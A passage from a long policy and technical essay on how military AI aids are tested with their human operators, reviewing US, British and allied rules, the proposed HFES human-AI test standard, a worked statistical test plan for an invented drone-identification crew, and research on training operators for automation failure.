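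Poisoning and evasion matter most to a crew because both can produce false output. Interrogation and extraction mainly threaten secrets, and operators may never notice them. The manual does not require a crew to be using the system during any of these attacks, so a test could show that the image recogniser misidentifies a decoy without showing whether an analyst would catch the mistake.

Testers must also keep one set of test data secret from the developers, and it must contain both familiar and unfamiliar examples. They could use this set to find realistic errors. If it had 2,000 images and the AI got 5% of them wrong, testers would have 100 genuine mistakes to choose from when they want to surprise a crew. Genuine mistakes are better than invented ones because they reflect the AI's actual weaknesses. The manual does not suggest or prohibit this use.

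Testers must also decide how much testing is enough. The manual gives two examples of how to judge this: how much the test data differ from the training data, and how closely they match real operating conditions. It gives no example for people, such as how many crews should face a first failure. A programme could therefore test its AI on 100,000 images, test six analysts using it, and meet the manual's examples of adequacy.

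### AI that the manual does not cover

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which an AI learns from examples labeled with the right answers. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error, as well as generative AI and "other advanced types of AI". The department intends to add them when test procedures mature.

The exclusion covers some of the AI with the most serious human factors problems. In Maven, for example, the manual's rules could apply to software that recognises vehicles in video but not to the language model that interprets the results. Developers often train dogfighting AI by reinforcement learning, so the exclusion is likely to affect air combat too. The department's general rules for operational testing still apply to these systems, but the specific duty to check whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour does not.

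The text is not entirely consistent, because its examples of what testers should plan for include "hallucinations", a generative AI problem that it defines as nonsensical or unfaithful "generated content". The passage may anticipate a later version of the manual or be an oversight. A cautious programme office could apply the human-machine clauses to a language model anyway, since they concern what users can predict and notice and don't depend on how the AI learned.

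The department does not seem to have revised the manual since 2024. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, includes changes up to 10 July 2026 and shows the manual with its original date, no change number and no related memorandum. The manual has apparently gone 19 months without an update on generative AI, while the Pentagon's AI strategy calls for adopting new models within 30 days of their release.

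The list might not show a waiver for a single system. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief operational tester, can approve exceptions for programmes on that office's oversight list. No general waiver of the manual is public.

The manual's rules are better for systems that change after they enter service. Programme managers must set criteria for when a fielded system needs more testing, and test strategies must identify which results testers will need to recheck. But each programme chooses its own criteria. One might repeat its tests with users whenever the display changes, and another only when the AI's accuracy falls. The second would not retest after an update that leaves accuracy unchanged but moves the errors to cases where the crew has learned to trust the AI.

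### What the practitioner guides add

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) offers a guide to human systems integration in tests of AI, dated April 2024 and subtitled "What to Consider in a Test & Evaluation Strategy". It organises the subject into 13 concepts. The guide is advisory, so a programme can consider all 13 and test only a few without breaking a rule. It is still a useful checklist for a small programme office with no human factors specialist, which might otherwise only give users a satisfaction questionnaire.

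The same office publishes a separate guide to testing whole systems. Separate guides are easier to use, but they could lead a programme to assign the two subjects to different teams. Those teams would then need to share their failure cases, because the human factors team needs the errors that the systems team finds in order to test recovery.

Two guidebooks cover developmental testing, which comes early enough to change the design. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems, which programmes don't have to follow, lists human systems integration, human-machine teaming and calibrated trust among the things to test. Calibrated trust is a better goal than the "confidence" in the binding manual, because it recognises that users can trust a system too much.

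The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook covers autonomous systems, which leave operators less to do. Bainbridge argued that operators lose skills they don't practice, which is a reason to do more human factors testing on these systems. A developmental test could compare operators who have just been flying a drone with others who have only watched it for two hours. If the second group takes much longer to recover from a fault, designers can still change what operators do while the drone flies itself.

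The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon revise its test policies to require continuing input from a system's users, repeated testing, and a role for testers in planning how to buy the system. The department agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, agreed partly with five, and rejected one. But user input does not measure how well users perform, and a user may comment on every version of a display without ever seeing it fail.

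### Weapons and Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets further binding rules for programmes that build autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons, including armed vehicles with people on board. The first version (2012), as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, counted a weapon as autonomous if, after someone had switched it on, it could choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator".

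The directive requires realistic developmental and operational testing, including analysis of unanticipated behaviour. Testing must give enough confidence that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. Operators need controls they can readily understand, information about the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The armed services must establish training and doctrine, and review them periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes.

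The directive's training requirement goes further than the manual's requirement to evaluate instructions and resources. It might have helped Patriot crews, whose training left out the known errors in their software. But the directive does not say how well an operator must understand a weapon or how a service should check that understanding. A service could meet the requirement with either a lecture on the system's limitations or a simulator session in which the system misidentifies a friendly aircraft.

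The 2012 version also listed causes of failure, which according to the Federation of American Scientists included human error, "human-machine interaction failures", malfunctions, poor communications, coding errors and cyberattacks. These cover several non-normal conditions a crew might face, but the list is part of a definition of failure and does not set out required tests.

When developers change a weapon after its initial operational test, the directive requires new checks that its safety features still work. The weapon may pass these checks even if its crew no longer understands how it behaves. For example, an update might make a drone continue its mission after losing its link instead of returning to base. The software could work correctly while the pilot still expected the drone to return.

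The directive is also about weapons, so it does not clearly cover software that only recommends targets. The human factors problem may be the same in both cases, since an operator who approves a bad recommendation can do as much harm as one who fails to stop an autonomous weapon.

President Trump ordered a new version in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update and required annual reviews afterwards. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The January 2023 version appears to be the latest public text.

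Senator Ruben Gallego worries that the new version will weaken testing. In a letter to Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) credits the existing rules with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographic area, can be stopped and resist enemy manipulation. The 90-day deadline and the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" make Gallego doubt that the Pentagon has analysed the risks. Gallego also asks how the Pentagon will prevent friendly fire caused by weapons or by AI targeting recommendations.

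The letter is a warning about what might happen, and a faster process would not necessarily be worse. The department could drop duplicate paperwork and keep every test with a crew. But tests with crews are easy to cut when time is short, because they need experienced people, a working simulator and a stable version of the software at the same time. Congress is also considering its own requirements. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

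### Britain, Europe and NATO

Britain's main policy is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Part 1 is a directive that defence organisations must follow. It is based on five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reducing bias and harm, and reliability. Each defence organisation must have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI.

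Naming a responsible officer addresses the kind of divided responsibility that left Patriot's training problems unfixed. The principle of understanding is also relevant, because people who work with an AI are supposed to understand it well enough for their role. But JSP 936 covers all AI in British defence, from office software to weapons, so it gives less guidance than the US manual on how to test a particular crew when the AI behaves unexpectedly.

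Defence Standard 00-251 sets more detailed requirements for human factors integration, the British counterpart of human systems integration. It covers defence equipment in general, not only AI, and binds a supplier when a contract includes it. A buyer could use it to require a test in which operators take over from a failed AI, but would have to specify the failure and the acceptable result.

The European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments cooperate on defence, included human factors in its 2025 work on trustworthy military AI. NATO research groups have studied human-autonomy teaming and how people can keep meaningful control of AI. Both bodies of work are only advice, because the agency cannot impose test rules on its members and a NATO research report is not an agreed NATO standard. They are useful mostly because they give allies common terms and methods. If British and American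 crews are to share an AI tool, as some did in the Las Vegas sprints, each country needs to know what the other means by "tested".

| Document | Binding? | Pass mark for the team | Number of users | Non-normal scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US operational test manual | Yes, unless the chief tester approves an exception | None | None | Four kinds of attack on the AI, in live-fire tests |
| US practitioner guides | No | None that binds | None that binds | None that binds |
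| US directive on autonomous weapons | Yes, for weapons | None | None | None |
| British AI policy, Part 1 | Yes | None | None | None |
| British human factors standard | If the contract includes it | None specific to AI | None specific to AI | None specific to AI |
| European and NATO work | No | None that binds | None that binds | None that binds |

### Whether each programme should set its own limits

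There is a good case for leaving the pass mark to each programme. In the invented example from the first section, unaided crews were right 85% of the time, the AI added ten points in normal conditions, and non-normal errors cost ten times as much. Rearranging the break-even formula gives the largest loss of accuracy in non-normal conditions that the gain in normal ones can make up for:

*l* = *g*(1 − *p*) / (*kp*)

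If 2% of cases are non-normal, crews with the AI break even when they are right in 36% of those cases. They need 76% if 10% of cases are non-normal, and about 83% if 30% are. A single pass mark of 76% would be too strict for the programme with 2% non-normal cases and too lenient for the one with 30%, even though all three programmes use the same AI. Breaking even is also a weak standard, since a commander may refuse to accept a 36% success rate in an emergency, whatever the average result across all cases.

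The right number of users also varies. If every crew in a test notices a surprise failure, 14 crews are enough to rule out a miss rate above about 20% with 95% confidence, but ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59. The smaller test might be enough for a tool that drafts supply schedules, where somebody will probably catch a mistake the next day, but it would be a poor basis for trusting an air defence crew.

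Crews would train for a fixed list of scenarios, and good scores on rehearsed problems are little evidence of how they would handle surprises. An enemy would also learn from the list which failures crews had practised.

But a programme office that chooses its own test has an interest in choosing one it can pass. For example, it can recruit eight crews, inject a failure they have rehearsed and report that all eight recovered. Independent review limits this for large programmes, because the chief tester's office must approve the test plans of those on its oversight list. How well the review works depends on the reviewers' time and expertise, and smaller programmes may not get it at all.

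The arguments for flexibility concern numbers and specific scenarios, and do not justify leaving out whole kinds of evidence. A binding rule could require every programme to test crews with and without the AI, in normal and non-normal conditions, and to include at least one surprise error by the AI. Each programme would still choose its pass mark and number of crews, but would have to record both before the test, along with its estimate of how often non-normal cases occur and the highest miss rate the test could fail to detect. A commander could then see that a perfect score from eight crews proves little. A proposed professional standard for human-AI testing would fill some of these gaps, but it would bind a military programme only if a government adopted it or wrote it into a contract.

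## The proposed human-AI test standard and a worked test plan

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a US professional association, is developing a standard for testing people and AI together, called Human-AI Systems Test and Evaluation (HAISTE). HFES has not announced how much testing the standard will recommend. A worked plan for a hypothetical crew that identifies drones suggests that a convincing test would be large. Finding out whether an AI aid makes people much more likely to miss one surprise error would alone take 164 operators.

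### What HAISTE would cover

The aim of HFES's *Proposed Standard* (2025) is "resilient performance of the human-AI system" in normal and off-normal situations, including some beyond what the AI can handle. Testers would have to consider whether people can reach their goals with the AI, whether they notice and react properly when it is wrong, and whether its presence changes how they work, for example when an operator stops scanning the sky because an AI does it.

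The planned contents include a classification of human-AI errors, ways to describe the conditions a system is designed for, and advice on scenarios, testbeds, measures, training and design. HFES describes HAISTE as guidance, and the list does not mention pass marks or a minimum number of users. The standard would apply to any type of AI, including the generative AI that the Pentagon's operational test manual leaves out. It would not cover tests of the AI alone, software security, privacy or legal compliance. Military testers would therefore still need security specialists to work out how an enemy might deceive the system.

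The working group started in October 2024. In August 2025 it had 12 members, from the Defense Department, industry, universities and other countries, and was still writing an outline. Organisations that wanted a say in the standard had until September 2025 to sign up. HFES's *Procedures for Canvass* (2024) requires the society to show evidence of consensus before the standard can be approved. In 2026, HFES listed a new draft on computer workstations among its technical standards, but no HAISTE draft.

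### The nine human readiness levels

HAISTE would tie its tests to the human readiness levels, an HFES scale that became an American National Standard in September 2021. The scale copies the nine technology readiness levels, which engineers use to report how mature a technology is. A mature technology can still be unfit for its users. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022) gives the example of Army equipment whose developers had not fully analysed the users' tasks or required that a soldier be able to carry it.

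*A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*, by Steelman and Handley, groups the levels into research (1 to 3), demonstration (4 to 6), and full-scale testing and use (7 to 9). The table summarises the evidence for each level in HFES's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021). This document is a draft, and the final version words levels 6 and 8 slightly differently.

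| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Research on what the likely users can and cannot do, and a list of possible problems |
| 2 | Design guidelines, a study of errors with similar systems, and a first choice of performance measures |
| 3 | An analysis of each user's tasks and decisions, and requirements that testers can check |
| 4 | Results from models, mock-ups and tests of parts of the job |
| 5 | Results from a working prototype in a simulation of parts of the mission, with users from outside the design team |
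| 6 | Objective measures of representative users in a realistic simulator or the real setting, over the full range of tasks, including emergencies and non-normal events |
| 7 | The same range of tasks with the final development system in its operational environment |
| 8 | The same range with the production system in mission operations, and solutions to the remaining problems |
| 9 | Records of errors, accidents and training results in service, and checks of each upgrade |

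Developers should consider non-normal conditions from level 4, but users do not have to face the full range until level 6, when the design is nearly finished. This is late, because changes cost up to 60 to 100 times as much once a design is final, according to estimates cited by HFES. A designer can learn a lot at level 4 by showing ten operators a paper mock-up with a wrong label.

The scale is most useful for spotting a programme whose engineering is further along than its human factors work. HFES rates a one-level lag as a moderate risk early on, but a high risk once the technology reaches level 6. An AI at technology level 6 and human level 4 would be a very high risk.

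The scale does not specify how much evidence is enough. Qualified experts decide whether the results at each level are satisfactory, so one programme could claim level 8 after testing six users and another after testing 160. The scale also rates the technology, not the current state of its users, so a level 9 system may still have an exhausted crew.

In *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, Yalim and Handley (2025) propose a technical and a social exit test at every level. To leave level 4, for example, a model that ranks maintenance jobs would have to reach its performance targets, and maintenance staff would have to try part of the job with an early prototype. Good model scores therefore could not make up for missing work with users. The maintenance example is only an illustration, and they acknowledge that AI that keeps learning is a challenge for the scale.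 They also report that the Defense Department was adopting the 2021 standard.

### An invented crew and its failures

Suppose a crew protects an airbase from small drones. Radar tracks appear on an operator's screen, and an AI aid labels each one as a hostile drone, a friendly drone, a bird or another aircraft, with a confidence percentage. The operator can check the label against a camera, a radio receiver and a list of friendly flights, and then tells the commander what the track is. The commander decides whether to jam it. All figures in this example are invented.

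The first step is to work out which failures to test. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a method that designers can use before building anything. The designers draw a diagram of what the person and the machine each do, mark every point where one passes information to the other, and ask the same questions at each point. Then they trace the causes and effects of each failure through the diagram.

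The example is an imaginary AI that recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. A real incident in December 2023 inspired it, in which a controller with a high workload missed a chance to get an aircraft with a fuel emergency on the ground sooner. The AI's recommended order might keep changing, or the controller might not understand it in time. If either happened often, the controller might start to ignore the AI, or follow it without understanding it.

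Six of their questions concern the machine's output. Applied to the drone crew's aid, they suggest these failures:

| Question | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: how often is the output acceptable? | The aid labels a hostile drone as a bird |
| Bias: do the errors follow a pattern? | Most of the errors involve drones flying low over water |
| Variability: does the same input give the same output? | The operator queries one track twice and gets two labels |
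| Stability: can a small change in the input change the output a lot? | The label flips between "bird" and "drone" as the track wobbles |
| Uncertainty: does the system handle and report confidence properly? | The screen shows 95% confidence while fog blocks the camera |
| Robustness: does performance fall gradually at the edge of the operating envelope? | The drone is a new type, and the aid labels it as a friendly one |

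Testers also ask whether operators use the output as the designers intended. If the "bird" label is only meant to lower a track's priority, an operator who never checks tracks with that label is misusing it. An operator who switches the aid off because its labels have kept changing for an hour is relying on it too little.

Tracing a failure shows where the crew could catch it. Suppose fog hides a hostile drone from the camera, so the aid relies on radar alone and labels the drone a bird. The track drops to the bottom of the list, and the operator does not check it or report it to the commander. But the radio receiver is picking up a control signal, which a bird would not emit. A test scenario needs a clue like this, because without one even a perfect operator would fail, and the remedy would be a better sensor.

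Larwood and colleagues do not claim their list is complete, and they have not tested whether analysts find more failures with it than without it. Testers should add errors the AI has made in its own trials, problems that experienced operators describe, and tricks devised by people playing the enemy. They can then choose the failures that would do the most harm and that a good crew could catch.

### Sixteen conditions

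The plan compares one group of operators who have the aid with another group who do not. Both groups see the same tracks.

| State of the AI | Operators with the aid | Operators without it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Correct labels | No labels |
| Misleading | A wrong label with high confidence, while the radio receiver shows the truth | No labels, with the same radio signal |
| Degraded | A frozen camera picture, which causes the aid to make more errors | No labels, with the same frozen picture |
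| Lost | The aid stops in the middle of a watch | No labels at any time |

Four states, two groups and two levels of difficulty make 16 conditions. On easy tracks the operator has one object to identify and plenty of time, while on hard tracks there are several objects and little time. Testers should set the difficulty by how well people do unaided, because the same cases do not always confuse both people and the AI, as Joint Activity Testing of nurses showed.

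If both groups identify only 60% of tracks correctly when the camera freezes, the problem is the camera, not the aid. In the "lost" condition, the comparison shows whether people who relied on the aid do worse without it than people who never had it.

### Time needed and time available

A correct identification helps only if the crew still has time to jam the drone. If radar detects an easy track at 3,000 metres and the drone flies at 30 metres per second, it arrives in 100 seconds. Jamming takes 20 seconds, so the operator has 80 seconds to identify the drone. Radar detects hard tracks at 1,500 metres, which leaves the operator 30 seconds at the same speed.

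Testers record the moments of detection, diagnosis and recovery. Detection is the moment the operator first questions the label, aloud or by changing it. Opening the radio display does not count by itself, because a careful operator may do that for every track. Diagnosis is the moment the operator correctly names the cause, such as a frozen camera, and recovery is the moment the operator reports the right identity. An operator can recover without a diagnosis by ignoring the aid and starting again, but may then trust the next wrong label.

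In *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, Sherry and Bashatah measure how often operators take longer than the time available, and suggest that this should happen in fewer than 0.1% of cases. Comparing averages is not enough, because both the time operators need and the time they have vary. An operator who needs 50 seconds on average may sometimes need 90.

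They applied this approach to 48 civilian accidents involving automated vehicles. In seven of the ten rear-end accidents with usable data, the driver could not have stopped in time. A drone test should include situations like that only to show that the system needs earlier warnings. Thirteen of the 48 accidents had no usable data, in some cases because the driver never reacted.

Operators who never react can also distort a crew test. Suppose that 50 of 62 operators recover in an average of 40 seconds, and the other 12 never notice the error. Reporting only the average would make the crew look fast. Testers should count the 12 as failures and report the share of all operators who recovered in time.

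Sherry and Bashatah also criticise how regulators allow for surprise in civilian aircraft tests. Test pilots know which fault is coming, so they wait a few seconds before responding to imitate a pilot caught by surprise. The assumed three-second reaction time dates from 1968, when crews watched autopilots constantly. Drone testers would do better to surprise their operators than to guess how long surprise would delay them.

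### Why testers have to cause the failures

Suppose the aid labels 300 test tracks without an error. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the test cannot rule out a rate that high. By the rule of three, the highest plausible error rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. At a base with 100 tracks a day, a 1% error rate would mean one wrong label a day.

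By the same rule, showing that a crew meets Sherry and Bashatah's 0.1% limit would take about 3,000 trials without a late response. They propose estimating the rate of late responses by computer simulation instead, with assumed times for each step of the operator's procedure. This is practical, but the estimate depends on how often the simulated operator is very slow, which is the hardest thing to learn from a small test with people.

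Testers have to inject errors, because waiting for them to occur naturally would waste most of the operators' time. If the aid is wrong once in 1,000 tracks, an operator who handles 60 tracks in a watch has only a 6% chance of seeing an error. But injecting too many errors makes operators unusually watchful.

Psychologists call this problem the low-prevalence effect. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as is known to happen in baggage screening and in reading medical scans. Unlike the first-failure effect, it does not end once the operator has seen an error.

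A simple model shows why even a sensible operator would behave this way. Suppose that the operator gives each track labelled "bird" a suspicion score. Real birds score 0 on average and mislabelled drones score 3, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. Let *q* be the share of these tracks that are really drones. To make as few mistakes as possible, the operator should question a track only if its score is above

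*t* = 1.5 + ln((1 − *q*) / *q*) / 3

| Share of "birds" that are drones | Threshold | Drones missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 7% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 22% |
| 1% | 3.0 | 51% |

The operator is equally good at telling drones from birds in every row. As drones become rarer, a larger share of the suspicious tracks are odd birds, so the operator does better by questioning fewer of them. If the operator treats a missed drone as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the last figure falls from 51% to 23%. Real operators do not calculate thresholds, and boredom may make them miss more. But the model shows how a test in which half the labels are wrong could make an ordinary crew look excellent.

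The plan deals with this by using two three-hour watches of 60 tracks each. In the first, operators with the aid see 59 correct labels and one wrong one, late in the watch. In the second, 24 of the 60 tracks involve a failure: eight misleading, eight degraded and eight lost. Half of each type are easy and half are hard. Testers can collect a lot of data quickly in the second watch, but they should report its results as a best case. Measuring ten later errors at a realistic rate of one in 100 would take 1,000 tracks, or 50 hours for each operator.

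### How many operators

Each operator can give only one answer about a first failure. If about 80% notice it, the number of people needed to estimate this share to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, is

*n* = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 62

This would not show whether the aid caused the misses, because some people would miss the same drone without it. Suppose that 80% of unaided operators identify the drone, but only 60% of those with the aid do. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number needed in each group is

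*n* = [1.96√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84√(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 82

The 0.7 is the average of the two rates. An hour of practice, two watches and an hour of questions take eight hours for each person, not counting breaks.

| Aim | Operators | Operator-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate an 80% detection rate to within 10 points | 62 | 496 |
| Tell 80% from 60% | 164 | 1,312 |
| Tell 80% from 70% | 588 | 4,704 |

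The plan's 164 operators are also enough to estimate the aided group's detection rate to within about nine percentage points. A test of this size would miss many smaller effects. For example, if the aid caused one operator in ten to overlook the drone, the difference would probably not be statistically significant.

A member of the test staff plays the commander from a script, so that each operator counts as a separate data point. Testing real pairs would show whether a commander catches the operator's mistakes, but each pair can experience a first failure only once, so the test would need twice as many people, 328 in total.

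Three hours is also a short time for operators to come to rely on the aid. Having each of the 82 operators with the aid use it for a 40-hour week first would add 3,280 operator-hours. It would take less extra time to let them use the aid in exercises they would be doing anyway, and add the surprise to an ordinary simulator session some weeks later.

The 82 operators should not all see the same wrong label, because the result might then apply only to that drone. With eight different errors, about ten operators would see each. That is too few to compare the errors, but enough to show whether any one error misleads nearly everyone who sees it.

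Testing later failures takes fewer operators, because each operator can face several. In the second watch, 82 operators see four easy misleading tracks each, for a total of 328 trials. An operator who is careful with one track tends to be careful with the next, so treating the trials as independent would overstate the precision of the results. If the correlation between an operator's results is 0.2, the effective number of independent trials is 328 / (1 + 3 × 0.2), or 205.

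### A pass mark for each condition

The programme office should set its pass marks before the test. For the drone aid, they might be:

| Condition | Pass mark for operators with the aid |
|---|---|
| Normal | Significantly more correct identifications in time than the unaided group on hard tracks |
| Misleading, first error | At least 66 of 82 operators notice it in time |
| Misleading, later errors | No more than 10 points worse than the unaided group at either difficulty |
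| Degraded | No more than 10 points worse than the unaided group at either difficulty |
| Lost | No more than 10 points worse than the unaided group at either difficulty, starting with the first track after the aid stops |

The pass mark is 66 of 82 operators because that is the lowest count that lets the programme say with reasonable confidence that the true rate of noticing the first error is above 70%. If 66 notice it, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 88%. An aid with a true rate of 70% would pass fewer than one time in 30, one at 80% about half the time, and one at 85% about nine times in ten. A contractor who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore has to aim for 85%.

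The test allows a 10-point margin because no test can prove that two groups are exactly equal. With 205 effective trials in each group, the estimated difference is accurate only to within about eight points. The aided group would therefore fail if it did more than about two points worse than the unaided group, since the true gap might then exceed 10. A commander who finds a 10-point loss unacceptable can choose a smaller margin, but the test would then need more operators.

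The aid has to meet every mark, so a large gain in normal conditions cannot make up for a collapse in performance when the label is wrong. This also makes the test harder to pass. The table contains eight marks, counting easy and hard tracks separately, and an aid with a 90% chance of meeting each one would have only a 43% chance of meeting them all if the results were independent. To offset this, the programme can test more people or agree in advance to repeat any condition that the aid narrowly fails, but it should not drop that condition afterwards.

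### What simulators, live trials and monitoring add

The main test takes place in a simulator with real operators. Before it, testers can run simulations without people to decide which arrangements to test. Singh and Szajnfarber simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield while a drone filmed the roads ahead. A person, an AI, or both judged whether each road was clear and chose the route. When they shared the work, the person might approve the AI's choice, pick from a list, or step in only to veto. Changing only the person's role significantly changed the results. For some arrangements, enlarging the map while keeping the density of mines the same did too.

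But the person in these simulations was a set of rules. In one arrangement, the simulated person grew more suspicious after each road classified as clear. The low-prevalence effect suggests that real people would often become less suspicious. A simulation like this can still help testers of the drone aid choose between approval and veto, or find combinations of speed and distance that leave too little time.

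Live trials show whether the simulator left something out, such as glare on the screen, generator noise or birds that behave oddly around the runway. Testers can fly real drones with the jammer disconnected and put a wrong label on the screen. A trial with 12 operators might be enough to reveal a serious problem with the simulator. It could not replace the main test, because even if all 12 noticed the wrong label, the true miss rate could be as high as 22%.

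*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally et al., 2020), a plan from the Institute for Defense Analyses, recommends live tests as well as simulations for behaviour that appears only when several people and machines interact. For example, friendly drone pilots might change their routes to avoid repeated queries from the identification crew, so that their flights no longer match the list of friendly flights. A test with one operator at one console would not reveal this.

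Porter and colleagues also suggest fielding a risky system in stages, much as hospitals give new doctors more responsibility as they prove themselves. The drone aid could start by labelling only birds, under supervision. It would also record, but not display, the hostile labels it would have given, and engineers could later check those labels against what the tracks turned out to be. This would provide thousands of realistic cases at no risk, but could not show how operators respond to labels they see.

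After fielding, the system should record each label, what the operator checked and what the operator reported. These records will not show the most dangerous errors, which are drones that both the aid and the operator call birds, because nobody investigates those tracks. Each month, a second analyst could review 300 randomly chosen tracks that both had called birds. By the rule of three, finding no drones in the sample would suggest that fewer than about 1% of all such tracks were drones.

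HFES also recommends that developers deliberately cause some errors to test whether the system for reporting human problems traces them to the right cause. If a report on a missed drone lists only "operator error", nobody will learn that the label was wrong or that the radio display was two menus away.

### Which updates need a new test

An update can change which tracks the aid gets wrong without changing its accuracy, so engineers should run the old and new versions on the same recorded tracks. Suppose each version gets 500 of 10,000 tracks wrong, but only 300 of those tracks are the same. Both versions are 95% accurate, but the new one gets 200 tracks wrong that the old one got right.

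| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A software repair that leaves every label and display the same | The software only |
| A new model with different errors | The first-error test, with operators who have not seen these errors |
| A new alarm, layout or way of showing confidence | Normal and misleading conditions |
| A new kind of drone, sensor or region | The list of failures, then every condition it affects |
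| A new role for the operator, such as vetoing instead of approving | Everything |

The full plan is too slow to repeat for every update. With four simulator consoles, testing 164 operators would take 41 working days, longer than the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new AI models. Each test also uses up 82 people who have never seen the aid fail. A force with 500 drone operators would run out of such people after six tests, unless new operators arrived or the new errors were different enough to surprise people again. It would be better to test small changes together and keep the old version available in the meantime.

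### What the plan cannot establish

The plan estimates what operators do when the aid is wrong, but not how often the aid will be wrong in war. It also cannot cover failures that nobody thought of. The eight errors in the first watch come from a list the testers wrote, so good results with them are only indirect evidence of how operators would handle an error that is not on the list.

Operators in a test are also probably more alert than they would be at four in the morning in the third month of a deployment. Adding night sessions would help show the effects of fatigue, but only monitoring in service can show the effects of months of habit.

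An enemy will keep looking for new ways to fool the aid. Porter and colleagues propose comparing how quickly an opponent can find a weakness with how quickly the developers can correct it. The drone programme could give the aid to a team playing the enemy and time how long they take to fool it. If the team learned in three days how to make a drone look like a bird, and a corrected version took 20 days to write and 41 to test, the crew would spend about two months with an aid that the enemy knew how to fool. Until the correction arrived, the crew's best protection might be an order to check the radio receiver for every track the aid labelled a bird, if the operators could do so and still keep up with the other tracks.

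## Training operators for AI failure

An order to check the radio receiver for every track labelled "bird" works only if operators keep checking and notice when the receiver contradicts the label. Training can help with both. Civilian experiments suggest that people check an automated aid more carefully after they have seen it fail than after they have only been warned that it might. But the improvement is often limited to the kind of failure they have seen.

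### Predictable and unpredictable practice

Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators, but they usually know which emergency is coming. Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested whether these skills carry over to surprises. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), an HFES news release, reports that 18 working Boeing 747 pilots all responded correctly to emergencies that unfolded as they had in training. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

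One of the emergencies was wind shear, a sudden change in the wind near the ground. In the familiar version, pilots heard a report from an aircraft ahead of them and then an automatic alarm. In the unexpected version they heard neither, so they had to recognise the wind shear themselves. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of surprise and a missing alarm. Both matter for AI, because a wrong answer from an AI usually comes without an alarm. The experiment may also have understated the effect of surprise, because each pilot faced seven abnormal events in about two hours and had good reason to expect another.

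Geven's explanation is that ordinary drills leave out practice in recognising an emergency in the many forms it can take. The Patriot crews' drills also lacked this practice.

Researchers in the Netherlands tested a remedy with 20 airline pilots in a flight simulator. All practised flying a light twin-engined aircraft with a failed engine or rudder. Ten knew before each run what would fail and how to respond, and repeated similar runs one after another. The other ten at first knew only that something would fail, and the researchers varied the order of the failures, their timing and the wind. Both groups spent about half an hour at the controls.

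In the test that followed, one engine gradually lost power and then the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the pilots with predictable practice lost control in the air. With so few pilots, the true difference in landing rates could plausibly be between about 27 and 87 percentage points. Even 27 points would be a large gain, and varying the practice took no extra simulator time.

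During practice, the pilots with varied training often took longer to identify what had failed, so an instructor who judged the courses by practice times would have picked the worse one.

Varied practice did not clearly help in another test, in which the airspeed indicator began to give false readings after take-off, a problem that neither group had practised. Both groups took about two minutes on average to identify it, with no significant difference between them. Ten pilots in each group are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the result suggests that varied practice taught pilots how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust rather than a general skill of handling surprises. The tests came soon after the practice, so they cannot show whether the benefit would last for months.

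### Hearing a warning and seeing a failure

Many AI courses tell users that the system can make mistakes. Manzey's group in Berlin tested the effect of such a warning. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with 24 engineering students who supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. The students first learned to find and repair faults by hand in a four-hour session. In a second session, they learned to use an automated aid that raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair.

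The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, half of the students then used an aid that failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults, while the other half used one that worked perfectly. The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

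Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the first missed alarm in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults during practice. At the second missed alarm, the figures were 22% and 18%, so experiencing one failure during the test made the warned students almost as good as the others at noticing the next. The groups had only about ten students each, but the difference at the first missed alarm is unlikely to be due to chance.

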